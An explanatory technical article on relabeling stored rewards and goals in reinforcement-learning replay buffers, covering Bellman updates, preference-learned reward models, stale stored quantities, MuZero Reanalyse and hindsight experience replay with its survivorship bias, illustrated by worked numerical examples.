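# Relabeling stored experience with an updated reward function

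## How agents learn from stored experience

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. Many agents keep a log of their behaviour and the rewards it earned, and train on it repeatedly. When an agent's developers change what earns reward, the logged behaviour is still accurate but the logged rewards are out of date. Relabeling means replacing the old rewards with new ones and training on the log again. This avoids collecting new experience, which can be expensive if the agent is a physical robot or if a person has to judge its behaviour. How well relabeling works depends on how accurate the new rewards are and what behaviour the log contains.

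### Reward and value

At each step, the agent is in a state s, which describes its situation, and picks an action a. The environment then returns a numerical reward r and the next state s′. Together, (s, a, r, s′) make up one transition. The replay buffer is the store of past transitions on which the agent keeps training. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, which assigns a probability to every action in every state.

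An agent that chased only the next reward would do badly at anything that takes preparation. The usual aim is therefore to maximise the return, the sum of all the rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less later rewards count than immediate ones. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now adds 0.81 to the return.

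A step's reward is what the agent receives immediately, while its value is the return the agent can expect from that step on, given how it will behave afterwards. Suppose an agent in an office has to walk to a desk, take a key from it and open a locked cabinet. Opening the cabinet has a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step has a reward of 0. At γ = 0.9, taking the key has a value of 0.9 and walking to the desk has a value of 0.81.

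### The Bellman update

A Q-function, or critic, is a learned estimate of these values: Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well from then on. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, improves the estimate one transition at a time with a form of the Bellman update:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The target, r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′), is the reward the agent received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The term in brackets is the difference between the target and the old estimate, and the learning rate α sets how much of that difference to close. If the transition ends the episode, the target is r.

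Part of the target is an estimate from the same Q-function that the update is correcting. This is called bootstrapping, and it lets value spread backward from an outcome to the actions that lead to it. Suppose every Q-value in the office starts at 0, α is 1, and the agent trains on its three steps in the order they happened. On the first pass, the Q-values for walking to the desk and taking the key stay at 0 because the steps after them still have Q-values of 0, while the Q-value for opening the cabinet rises to 1. Taking the key rises to 0.9 on the second pass, and walking to the desk rises to 0.81 on the third, so value moves back one step per pass. Lin (1992), in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, noted that replaying a sequence in reverse speeds this up. Here, a single reverse pass would produce all three values, but a realistic learning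 rate, well below 1, requires many passes.

Real problems have too many states for a table of Q-values, so a neural network estimates the values instead. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) uses an algorithm called soft actor-critic to train simulated robots. The algorithm draws random transitions from the replay buffer and adjusts the Q-network, called the critic, to shrink the squared gap between Q(s, a) and the target. It computes the next state's value from a delayed copy of the critic, so that the target does not shift with every adjustment, and adds a bonus for keeping the policy varied. A second network holds the policy and is trained to favour actions that the critic rates highly.

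The Bellman target also gives an exact meaning to the philosophical distinction between intrinsic and instrumental value. An action's value is the sum of its immediate reward and the discounted value of the state it leads to. That discounted value is the action's instrumental value. Taking the key gives no immediate reward, so its value of 0.9 is entirely instrumental.

Now suppose someone empties the cabinet, so that opening it gives a reward of 0. The critic's value for the key is still 0.9, which is stale, meaning it dates from an earlier reward function. It falls only after one update lowers the value of opening the cabinet and a later update propagates that lower value to the key. If the buffer still lists a reward of 1 for opening the cabinet, every replay of that record pushes the value of opening it back up.

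### On-policy, off-policy and offline learning

On-policy methods train only on data from the current policy and discard it once the policy changes. Off-policy methods can also use data from other policies, such as an older version of the agent, a human operator, or a different program. The policy or mixture of policies that produced the data is called the behaviour policy.

Q-learning is off-policy because of the "max" in its target. Suppose a stored episode shows the agent taking the key and then wandering off to the window. A method that averaged observed returns would count that episode as a zero for taking the key. Q-learning instead uses the estimated value of the best next action once the agent has the key, so taking the key still gets a value of 0.9. With a table of values, Q-learning provably reaches the optimal values if every state–action pair keeps receiving updates and a few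 technical conditions hold. Updating every pair requires enough coverage, the range of states and actions that appear in the data.

Neural networks weaken the guarantee, since adjusting the estimate for one state also shifts the estimates for others. Lin worried that repeated training on bad old actions would lower the estimates of good ones, and so replayed a record only if the current policy would still choose its action with some minimum probability. For Q-learning, thresholds of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 worked about equally well, while using none worked badly. For the adaptive heuristic critic, which estimates how good each state is under the current policy, the best threshold was roughly 0.2, and performance depended heavily on it. This difference would be expected if only Q-learning is off-policy. Q-learning's need for any threshold seems to come more from the small networks used in 1992,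 because soft actor-critic samples from its whole buffer without one.

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent from a fixed dataset with no new interaction. The agent therefore cannot discover that it has overrated an action by trying it and seeing the result. Many offline algorithms compensate by assigning deliberately low values to actions the data do not cover, an approach known as pessimism or conservatism.

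### Why old transitions outlive a change of reward

The environment's dynamics determine the probability of reaching s′ after taking action a in state s, and this probability does not depend on the reward. For example, a key opens a cabinet whether or not there is a prize inside. So when the reward function changes, s, a and s′ are still a valid sample of the dynamics, and only r is wrong. Lin's condition for using replay was that the laws of the environment should not change, or at least not quickly, because past experience could otherwise become irrelevant or even harmful. When the reward function changes, that condition still holds for everything in the record except the reward.

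The same holds when the goal changes. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, point out that an agent's goal does not affect the dynamics, so one can rewrite a trajectory gathered for one goal as if the agent had been pursuing another. However, the rewritten trajectory is off-policy, because an agent with the second goal would have acted differently. An on-policy method cannot properly use it.

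Relabeling requires that the new reward can be computed for old steps, and Matthews and colleagues assume exact access to the reward function for this purpose. The log must also contain behaviour relevant to the new reward. If an agent has always walked to the cabinet, its log contains few records of the window, and relabeling does not add any.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Often nobody can write the new reward as a formula. People find it easier to say which of two backflips is better than to score one on an absolute scale. A reward model is a network trained on such comparisons to predict reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and recorded which clip they preferred. A preference pair is the two clips together with that label. The researchers split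 the label evenly if the person called the clips equally good, and dropped the pair if the person could not compare them.

To fit the model they used the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and which, according to *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026), most work on preference-based learning has adopted. Add up the predicted rewards over the steps of each clip, and call the two sums R_A and R_B. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip A is

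P(A over B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(R_B − R_A))

The model's predicted probability depends only on the difference between the sums. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for a clear preference is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice.

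Suppose clip A has two steps with predicted rewards 0.5 and 1.5, and clip B has two steps with 0.8 and 0.2. The sums are 2 and 1, a difference of 1, so the model predicts that the person will choose clip A with probability 0.73. If the person chose A, the loss is 0.31, and training nudges the sums further apart. At a difference of 2, the probability would be 0.88 and the loss 0.13. If the person chose B, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the sums in the opposite direction nearly three times as strongly.

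The label in this example constrains only the total reward of each clip. Rewards of 1.0 and 1.0 for the steps in clip A would have fitted it as well as 0.5 and 1.5. But each transition in a replay buffer needs its own reward, so the reward model has to use other pairs, in which similar steps appear alongside different ones, to learn how to divide the total.

The comparisons also do not determine the overall level of the rewards. Adding 1 to the reward at every step does not change any prediction about clips of equal length, but it can change what the agent should do. In the office, an extra 1 per step would make the trip to the cabinet worth 3.52, while staying away from it forever would be worth 10. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by rescaling the predicted rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread. This is a convention and cannot recover the true level, because the labels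 contain no information about it.

The researchers assumed a 10% chance that any response was random, because people sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. This keeps the predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95, so a single mistake can't produce an enormous loss. They also trained several reward models on different resamplings of the data, rescaled each one, and averaged them. Humans judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, so the agent relied on the reward model's extrapolation for nearly all of its experience.

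Developers of language models use the same formula on text. The state is in effect the prompt, the action is the whole reply, and the reward model gives the pair a single score. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into one number. Developers usually train it for one pass through the preference data, because more passes tend to cause overfitting.

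### Where replay came from

Experience replay dates from the early 1990s, when Lin proposed it in *Self-Improvement Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (1991) as one of three ways to speed up slow learning algorithms, along with learning a model of the environment and learning from a teacher. Lin's longer 1992 paper compared eight combinations of these methods in a small simulated world, where the agent had to find food, get around obstacles and escape moving enemies. In that paper, Lin argued that using an experience once and discarding it is wasteful when some experiences are rare and others, such as those that damage the agent, are better not repeated.

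Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, studied an agent whose goal keeps changing. Her algorithm, DG-learning, transferred what it learned about one goal to others and beat ordinary Q-learning in a moderately large artificial test world. Veeriah, Oh and Singh (2018), in *Many-Goals Reinforcement Learning*, credit this work with all-goals updating, in which the agent uses each transition to update its estimates for every goal it could have. Q-learning allows this because it is off-policy, but the computation grows in proportion to the number of goals. Matthews and colleagues reduced it with a network that outputs the values for all goals at once. With 512 goals, their method ran about a third slower than learning about a single goal, while rewriting every transition for every goal was 264 times slower than their method. Most work between Kaelbling's paper and theirs used only one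 or a few well-chosen goals per transition, most notably hindsight experience replay (2017), which substitutes a goal the agent later reached.

Replay became standard in the 2010s, when researchers combined Q-learning with deep neural networks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) presents replay and delayed target networks as among the ideas that stabilised this combination. Successive steps of an episode are very similar, so sampling at random from a large buffer gives the network more varied training data.

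Learned rewards were at first a reason not to reuse old data. Christiano and colleagues kept updating their reward model while the agent trained, so they chose on-policy methods, which cope better with a changing reward but don't reuse old data. Soft actor-critic needs less experience because it reuses past data, but Lee and colleagues noted that this reuse also makes it fragile when the reward changes. To address this, they recomputed every reward in the buffer each time the reward model changed.

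## What relabeling changes in a stored record and what it leaves

To relabel a transition, a program reads (s, a, r, s′) from the replay buffer and replaces r with the reward that the new reward function gives that step. The states and the action stay the same. The program then trains the critic on the relabeled record. It can relabel the whole buffer as soon as the reward function changes, or only the records it draws for each training update.

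### Relabeling the whole buffer or only the sampled records

In Lee and colleagues' method, simulated robots first explore without a task, and the program stores a novelty reward with each step, based on how far the new state lies from similar states in the buffer. After training the reward model on a teacher's comparisons, the program overwrites every stored reward, including the novelty rewards. In the locomotion tasks this happens every 20,000 steps. In between, the program stores new steps with the current model's reward.

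Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Bias-reduced Multi-step Hindsight Experience Replay for Efficient Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning*, relabel records when they sample them. Their program draws a batch, gives some of the records a goal that the robot reached later in the same episode, and computes the reward for that goal. It trains on these altered copies and leaves the originals in the buffer, so a record can have a different goal and reward each time the program draws it.

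*Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the large amount of computation needed to relabel the whole buffer as the main limitation of Lee and colleagues' approach. But relabeling records each time they are sampled can take more. In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2024) ran the same algorithm with one training update per step, 1,024 records per update in most locomotion tasks, and 20,000 steps between feedback sessions. With those settings, relabeling on sampling would compute about 20 million rewards between sessions, while relabeling the whole buffer would compute about 1 million at most, because training lasts about a million steps. Relabeling on sampling takes less computation when the reward function changes every few updates or the buffer is very large.

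### The key and the door

Suppose an agent starts in state A. It can leave, which gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the episode, or take a key, which gives 0 and leads to state B. At B, its only option is to open a door, which ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9. As long as the reward for opening the door is 1, opening it has a value of 1 and taking the key has a value of 0.9. This is more than the 0.5 for leaving, so the agent takes the key.

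The agent's developers now cut the door's reward to 0 and relabel every record of the door. Once the critic has retrained, the door and the key both have a value of 0, and the agent leaves. As with the emptied cabinet, this takes some time. If the learning rate is 0.1 and each round of training updates the key's value and then the door's, the key's value first falls below 0.5 in the fifteenth round. Until then the agent keeps taking the useless key, even though every label in the buffer is correct.

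If a fraction f of the door records keep the old reward of 1, the critic is trained on different rewards for the same action, and its estimate settles near their average, f. The key's value is then 0.9f, so the agent takes the key if 0.9f > 0.5, or f > 5/9 (about 56%).

| Door records with the old label | Value of the door | Value of the key | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | Leave |
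| 30% | 0.30 | 0.27 | Leave |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.45 | Leave |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.54 | Take the key |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.90 | Take the key |

The threshold depends on the reward for leaving. If that reward were only 0.1, the agent would take the key whenever more than 1/9 of the door records had the old label. A reward model that wrongly gave a reward of 1 to the same share of records would have the same effect.

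An agent that is still collecting experience can correct this by itself, because each trip through the door adds a record with a reward of 0. If 60 of 100 door records have the old label, nine more trips lower the share of old labels to 55%. An agent that learns offline adds no records, so the share stays at 60%.

Muslimani and Taylor filled the buffer with 50,000 steps of poor behaviour, mostly from a random policy, and gave each step a reward of zero. The agent performed worse when they left those zeros in place and relabeled only the other steps as the reward model changed. The true rewards for random behaviour in their locomotion tasks were close to zero, so the labels were not far wrong. The problem may have been that a reward model trained on comparisons has no fixed zero point, so its rewards for similar steps elsewhere in the buffer could drift away from the frozen ones.

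### Other stored quantities that can be stale

Many algorithms store more than the four parts of a transition. Relabeling the reward does not automatically update stored quantities calculated from the old reward.

| Stored quantity | Does a new reward label refresh it? | What the program has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Goal or instruction | No | Replace it with the goal that the new reward is for |
| Multi-step return | Only if every reward in the sum has a new label | Add up the new rewards and the current critic's estimate |
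| Return-to-go | Only if every later reward has a new label | Add up the rewards again from the end of the episode |
| Advantage | No | Recompute it with the new rewards and a retrained value network |
| Value and policy targets from a search | No | Retrain the networks and run the search again |
| Replay priority | No | Recompute the error or reset the priority |
| Probability of the action | It does not need refreshing unless the goal changes | Keep the original number |

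**Multi-step returns.** The one-step target in the Bellman update uses a single reward. An n-step return uses n rewards before it turns to the critic:

y = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿ maxₐ Q(sₙ, a)

An n-step target can be wrong even with correct rewards if the stored actions were poor. In the office example from the previous section, an agent took the key and then wandered to the window. The one-step target for taking the key is 0.9. The two-step target includes the detour. From the window, the agent needs one step to get back to the cabinet, so the window has a value of 0.9 and the target is 0.81 × 0.9, or 0.73. Yang and colleagues proved that the size of this error is the sum, over the later steps, of the discounted gap between the value of the current policy's action and the value of the stored action, so it is zero when n is 1. In their simulated robot tasks, performance fell when n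 was large. They reduced the error by giving more weight to shorter returns, or by using a learned model of the dynamics to simulate what the current policy would do.

**Returns-to-go.** A decision transformer is a network that chooses actions based on the recent history and a return-to-go, which is the total reward it should still collect before the episode ends. *Q-learning Decision Transformer* (2022) recomputes the returns-to-go in stored episodes by working backward from the end. At each step, it adds the reward to the larger of the next step's return-to-go and a learned estimate of the next state's value. In the key-and-door example, if the door's reward is now 0 but the value estimate for B is still 1, taking the key keeps its old return-to-go of 1. The value estimate therefore has to be retrained before the returns-to-go are recomputed.

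**Advantages.** An advantage estimates how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same state. Programs usually calculate it by subtracting a value estimate from a multi-step return, so it depends on both the rewards and the value network, and can become stale even when the reward function stays the same. Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated control tasks for *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020). They compared four ways of making several passes over the same batch of experience, and recomputing the advantages at the start of each pass worked best. In networks with a memory, the stored hidden states, which summarise earlier steps, also become stale, and the agent in *Generalization, Mayhems and Limits in Recurrent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) can refresh these too.

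Some methods use old advantages. *Policy as Data* (2026) bases each new policy on an average of past advantages, so it keeps the old labels. A longer history reduces noise but pulls the policy toward its older versions. Averaging makes sense while all the labels measure the same objective, but after the reward function changes, the old advantages still measure success at the previous objective.

In *Prioritized Experience Replay*, Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015) proposed replaying surprising transitions more often. Their program stores each transition's last error, the gap between the critic's estimate and its target, and uses its size as the transition's priority. To avoid sweeping the whole buffer, the program updates a priority only when it replays that transition, so a transition with a small error may wait a long time for its next replay.

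Leaving stored priorities unchanged can delay learning after a reward change. When the reward for the door is 1 and the critic values it at 1, the door records have almost no error and a very low priority. Cutting the reward to 0 raises the error to 1, but the stored priority stays low. With the exponent of 0.6 that Schaul and colleagues used, the program draws a record with a priority of 0.01 about 16 times less often than one with a priority of 1. The records that have changed most could therefore be among the last the critic trains on. Schaul and colleagues give new transitions the highest priority so that the agent replays each at least once, and a program could treat relabeled transitions the same way.

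Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that stale priorities also hurt the training of language models, whose policies change quickly (*Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*). They made each priority shrink exponentially with age, which limits the influence of old records but does not identify those whose reward has changed.

**Action probabilities.** Some methods store the probability that the behaviour policy gave to the action it took. This number does not go stale, because it describes what happened at the time. The program needs it to compute the importance ratio, which is the current policy's probability for the action divided by the stored one. Weighting each record by this ratio corrects for the difference between the two policies, but the correction becomes noisy as they diverge. Ma and colleagues measure the loss with the effective sample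 size, which is the number of fresh records that would be as informative as n old ones:

effective sample size = n / (1 + variance of the ratio) ≤ n · exp(−D)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the current policy differs from the old one. At D = 1, a thousand old records are worth at most 368 fresh ones, and at D = 3 they are worth at most 50. A new reward tends to increase D, because the policy moves away from the behaviour that suited the old reward.

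Changing the goal makes the stored probability wrong, because the policy might have given the action a different probability under the new goal. *Online Decision Transformer* (2022) gives its agent a high target return while it acts, then replaces that target in the record with the return the agent achieved. Without this replacement, training on a simulated hopping robot quickly stalled at a poor level. But this method trains the network to imitate actions and does not use importance ratios. *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients* (2026) uses importance ratios, and found that the same replacement made them unreliable. Removing the replacement made training more stable and improved performance.

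### Recomputing targets with MuZero Reanalyse

MuZero is a Google DeepMind program that learns to play Atari and board games without access to their rules. It learns a model that predicts rewards, values and good moves, and uses it to search possible futures before each move, running 50 simulations per move in Atari. The share of simulations that start with each action becomes the training target for the policy. The value target combines observed rewards with an estimate of the value of a later state. As the network improves, stored targets become worse than those a new search would produce.

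*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced a version of its algorithm that repeats the search on stored observations with the latest network. The new search result served as the policy target in 80% of updates. The value target was the sum of five stored rewards and an estimate from a recent copy of the network. In *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues (2021) extended this method, called Reanalyse, to learn entirely from stored data. When 99.5% of the targets came from stored data, the agent reached a median of 127% of human performance on 57 Atari games with only 20 million frames of play. They also trained it offline on another agent's recorded play in 46 games, and it matched or beat that agent in 44.

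Reanalyse refreshes the search targets, which relabeling leaves unchanged, but it relies on the stored rewards being correct. If the door's reward fell to 0 and the records still listed it as 1, repeating the search would keep producing targets that favor the key. A program that combined the two methods would have to relabel the rewards, retrain the network's reward and value predictions, and then repeat the search. If it searched before retraining, the new targets would still reflect the old reward.

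Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested a value target that came only from the new search and ignored the stored rewards. It lowered the median score from 127% to 115%, so multi-step returns helped here, although long ones worsened the performance of Yang and colleagues' robots. One likely reason is that MuZero's data came from earlier versions of an agent with the same objective, whereas Yang and colleagues relabeled data for goals that the robot had not been pursuing. Data from before a reward change are probably more like Yang and colleagues' data. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) compromises by using fewer stored rewards for older data and repeating the search at the state where those rewards end.

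### What relabeling cannot change

Relabeling cannot add missing states or actions to the buffer, as the office example showed. If every stored episode at A takes the key, new labels for the key and the door do not show how much reward leaving would bring. Reanalyse has the same limit. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that if an action never appears in the data, the model cannot learn to predict its reward.

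Relabeling also leaves the weights of the critic and the policy unchanged, so the new rewards affect the agent's behaviour only through further training. In soft actor-critic, the delayed copy of the critic slows that effect. With Lee and colleagues' settings, the copy moves 0.5% of the way toward the critic after every second update. Even if the critic learned the new values instantly, the copy would need about 280 updates to close half of the gap.

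## Relabeling the goal in hindsight

A robot learning to push a box to a marked spot will usually leave it somewhere else. If the robot is rewarded only when the box is on the spot, nearly every record in its buffer has the same reward, and the critic can learn almost nothing from them. Hindsight experience replay relabels these records as if the goal had been the place where the box ended up, and recomputes the rewards. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) compares this to a hockey shot that misses to the right of the net but would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

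### The algorithm

The critic and the policy both take the goal as an input, so the critic estimates Q(s, a, g), the return from taking action a in state s when the goal is g. The program also needs a way to check whether a state meets a goal, and a way to find a goal that a given state meets. For the box, a goal is a position, and a state meets it if the box is within a fixed distance of that position. The reward is 0 if the next state meets the goal and −1 otherwise. Training repeats four steps:

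1. Pick a goal and a starting state, and run the policy for one episode.
2. Compute the reward at each step for that goal, and store the transitions.
3. Pick substitute goals from the states that the episode reached. For each one, recompute the rewards and store another copy of the transitions with the new goal and rewards.
4. Draw random transitions from the buffer, and train on them with an off-policy algorithm.

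Suppose the agent in the office has to reach the cabinet, but walks to the desk, then the door, then the window. It gets a reward of −1 at each step. If the program changes the goal to the window, the rewards become −1, −1 and 0. Training on the relabeled copy teaches the critic how to reach the window. Because one network handles every goal, this can also improve its estimates for goals the agent has never reached.

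The new labels are exact because the reward is a known function of the state and the goal. The program computes the same reward it would have given if the window had been the original goal. A learned reward model, by contrast, can be wrong about behaviour it has not seen.

### Choosing the substitute goal

Andrychowicz and colleagues compared four ways of choosing substitute goals:

| Strategy | Substitute goals for a transition |
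|---|---|
| Final | The state at the end of the episode |
| Future | k random states from later in the same episode |
| Episode | k random states from anywhere in the same episode |
| Random | k random states from all of training so far |

They tested these strategies on three simulated robot-arm tasks: pushing a box, sliding a puck to a spot beyond the arm's reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air. Every strategy except "random" solved pushing and lifting almost perfectly. "Future" with k = 4 or 8 did best overall, and was the only strategy that came close to solving sliding. Performance fell when k was above 8, because too few of the records still had their original goal. One record in five keeps its original goal at k = 4, and one in nine at k = 8.

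The substitute goals become harder as the policy improves. A random policy barely moves the box, so its substitute goals are easy. In later episodes the box ends up further from where it started, so the agent gets a curriculum automatically.

Relabeling with a substitute goal teaches the agent only how to reach places it has already been. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *GCHR* that relabeling therefore leaves some of the stored experience unused. Their method takes several goals that an episode visited, checks which actions a slowly updated copy of the policy would take to reach each one, and pulls the policy for the original goal toward that mixture of actions. The method used stored data more efficiently than earlier methods that combined hindsight replay with imitation of the agent's own past actions. Their analysis assumes that all states meeting the same goal are about equally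 good starting points for other goals. This may not hold if, for example, a puck is at rest in one of those states and sliding fast in another.

### Bit flipping and a robot arm

Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested the method on a toy problem. The state is a row of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the agent has n steps to turn a random starting row into a random target row. The reward is −1 until the rows match. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so an agent without hindsight replay is very unlikely ever to get a reward other than −1. Q-learning with a neural network solved the problem for up to 13 bits (8,192 rows) without hindsight replay and up to 50 bits with it.

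Without hindsight replay, the actor-critic algorithm DDPG solved none of the three robot-arm tasks. Adding a bonus for visiting rarely seen states led to some progress, but only on sliding. With hindsight replay, DDPG solved all three tasks almost perfectly. To make lifting easier, the researchers began half of its training episodes with the box already in the gripper, but they later found that this was unnecessary if some of the goals were on the table.

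Hindsight replay also helped when the goal was the same in every episode, although the agent learned faster when it trained on many goals. When the researchers tried rewarding the robot for moving the object closer to the goal, DDPG failed on every task, with or without hindsight replay. In some runs the robot learned not to touch the box, possibly because pushing it the wrong way lowered the reward.

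The researchers then moved the lifting policy to a physical robot without further training. It succeeded in two of five trials. After they retrained it in simulation with random errors of about 1 cm added to its observations, it succeeded in all five.

### When a lucky outcome looks reliable

In an environment with random outcomes, hindsight replay can bias the critic's value estimates even though every label is correct. Each stored transition is a valid sample of the dynamics, but hindsight replay selects substitute goals based on what happened, which changes how often successes and failures appear under each goal.

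Suppose a robot can take a shortcut that reaches goal G in one step with probability 0.25 and otherwise lands it in a ditch, which ends the episode. A longer route always reaches G in six steps. Reaching G ends the episode with a reward of 1, and all other rewards are 0. At γ = 0.9, the shortcut has a value of 0.25 and the longer route 0.59, so the robot should take the longer route.

The robot tries the shortcut 100 times, reaching G 25 times and landing in the ditch 75 times. With k = 4, the program stores the 100 original records and adds four relabeled copies of each. The 25 successes produce 100 more successful records with the goal G. The 75 failures produce 300 records with the ditch as the goal, which do not affect the estimate for G. The buffer now has 200 records of the shortcut with the goal G, of which 125 are successes, so the critic's estimate is 125/200, or 0.63, and the robot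 takes the shortcut even though it fails three times out of four.

| Substitute goals per transition (k) | Shortcut records with goal G | Successes among them | Estimated value of the shortcut | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 25 | 0.25 | Longer route |
| 1 | 125 | 50 | 0.40 | Longer route |
| 4 | 200 | 125 | 0.63 | Shortcut |
| 8 | 300 | 225 | 0.75 | Shortcut |

*USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) calls this a survivorship bias. In its simulated driving task, a car trained with hindsight replay learned to run red lights. In another task, a robot could take a "freeze" action that moved it to a random place and held it there for the rest of the episode. The robot learned to freeze every time, because wherever it landed became a substitute goal, which made freezing look like a good way to reach any goal. The paper cites an earlier proof that this bias does not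 arise in deterministic environments, where the same action in the same state always has the same result.

### Two corrections

Schramm and colleagues correct the bias by giving each record a weight. Their critic takes two goals, the one the policy was pursuing and the one used to compute the reward. A second output of the same network estimates how likely a goal is to be chosen as a substitute. The program also mixes in goals chosen without looking at the outcome. The weight is

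W = p(g | s, a) / [ α p(g | s, a) + (1 − α) p(g | s′) ]

Here p(g | s, a) is the probability that g becomes a substitute goal after action a in state s, p(g | s′) is the same probability once the next state s′ is known, and α is the share of goals chosen without looking at the outcome.

In the shortcut example with k = 4, half of the records with the goal G have it because the robot was originally trying to reach G, so α = 0.5. The probability p(G | s, a) is 0.25, while p(G | s′) is 1 after a success and 0 after a failure. This gives each success a weight of 0.4 and each failure a weight of 2. The 125 successes then count as 50 and the 75 failures as 150, so the estimate is 50/200, the correct value of 0.25.

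Very uneven weights make training noisy, so the researchers limit them to a range, and roughly 0.77 to 1.3 worked best. In the example, this would give an estimate of 0.50, which is still too high but below the 0.59 for the longer route.

The correction helped most in tasks with random outcomes. When a simulated robot threw a ball that wind blew off course half the time, it succeeded 75% of the time with the correction and 55% without it. In a simulated navigation task with a path that was sometimes blocked, the success rate was close to 100% with the correction and about 50% without it. A physical robot reached six of ten goals with the correction and four of ten without it, but ten goals are too few to establish a difference. The two methods performed about equally on deterministic robot-arm tasks. The correction requires about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per batch.

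In *ARCHER*, Lanka and Wu (2018) had earlier proposed a different source of bias. They argued that relabeling treats the stored action as the one the policy would have chosen for the new goal, when the policy would probably have chosen something else. To compensate, they made rewards numerically larger in relabeled records than in original ones. With rewards of −1 and 0, for example, a failure might receive −2 in an original record and −0.5 in a relabeled one. On two simulated tasks, reaching a target with an arm and flicking a spinner into position, agents learned faster with this change and slower with the opposite change. Ordinary hindsight replay sometimes caught up later.

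The speed-up may not come from removing a bias, because a one-step target uses the stored action only for its outcome and does not require that the policy would have chosen it. Lanka and Wu's change would also make the shortcut problem worse, because the extra successes come from relabeled records and would be weighted even more heavily.

### Multi-step returns after relabeling

An n-step target carries the reward for reaching a substitute goal back n steps in one update, which is useful when successes are rare. However, the stored actions were chosen for a different goal, so the error that poor actions introduce into the target is larger than usual.

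The standard remedy is to weight records by the importance ratio, but Yang and colleagues showed that this helps little when the policy is deterministic and actions are continuous. A stored action almost never matches the policy's action exactly, so the correction removes everything after the first step. They proposed two other remedies. A weighted average of shorter and longer returns did better on most of the arm tasks, while simulating the current policy with a learned model did better on the robot-hand tasks. Both used only two or three steps.

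*Bias Resilient Multi-Step Off-Policy Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Wu and Chen, 2023) extended this to seven steps in robot tasks and ten in grid worlds. It distinguished shooting bias, the error that builds up on the way to the goal, from shifting bias, the error that builds up at the goal itself.

Shifting bias arises because the episode continues after the agent reaches the goal. Suppose a box is at its goal position, where leaving it alone has a value of 0. In a stored episode, the robot keeps it there for one step and then knocks it off for two, so the rewards are 0, −1 and −1. At γ = 0.98, they add up to −1.94, and the three-step target for keeping the box in place is −1.94 or lower. Part of this error then carries over to the value of every state on the way to the goal. Wu and Chen stop adding up stored rewards at the first state that meets the goal and use the critic's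 estimate from there, which brings the target in this example back to 0.

To reduce shooting bias, they gave targets above the critic's current estimate three times as much weight as targets below it. A high target may mean that the stored actions were better than those the current policy would choose. Their seven-step and ten-step agents had higher success rates than one-step hindsight replay on four of eight tasks and matched it on the rest. On the largest grid, some runs succeeded more than 95% of the time and others about 30%. All of these environments were deterministic. If outcomes were random, giving high targets more weight would probably also favor lucky outcomes.

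### Why −1 and 0 train better than 0 and 1

Using rewards of 0 for failure and 1 for success, instead of −1 and 0, adds 1 to the reward at every step. Here the episode continues after the agent reaches the goal, so the change raises every value by the same amount, 1/(1 − γ), which is 50 at γ = 0.98, and the best action stays the same. In the office example, adding 1 per step changed the best behaviour because opening the cabinet ended the episode.

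Yet the choice can decide whether training succeeds. Zhang and Stadie (2022), in *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective*, compared the two on simulated robot-arm tasks with all other settings equal, and found that −1 and 0 were crucial for success. They argue that the offset of 50 is so large that learning eventually diverges. With −1 and 0, the critic's values also have a natural meaning, because each is roughly the negative of the number of steps left to the goal.

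They also tested a version that sets the value to 1 when the agent reaches the goal and ignores everything afterwards. This avoids the large offset but does not teach the policy to stay at the goal.

The advantage does not appear on every task. In four of five tasks with a limited set of actions, the two reward schemes had success rates within about three percentage points of each other. In the fifth, landing a simulated spacecraft, the success rate was 51% with rewards of −1 and 0 and 39% with rewards of 0 and 1.

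### Learning about every goal at once

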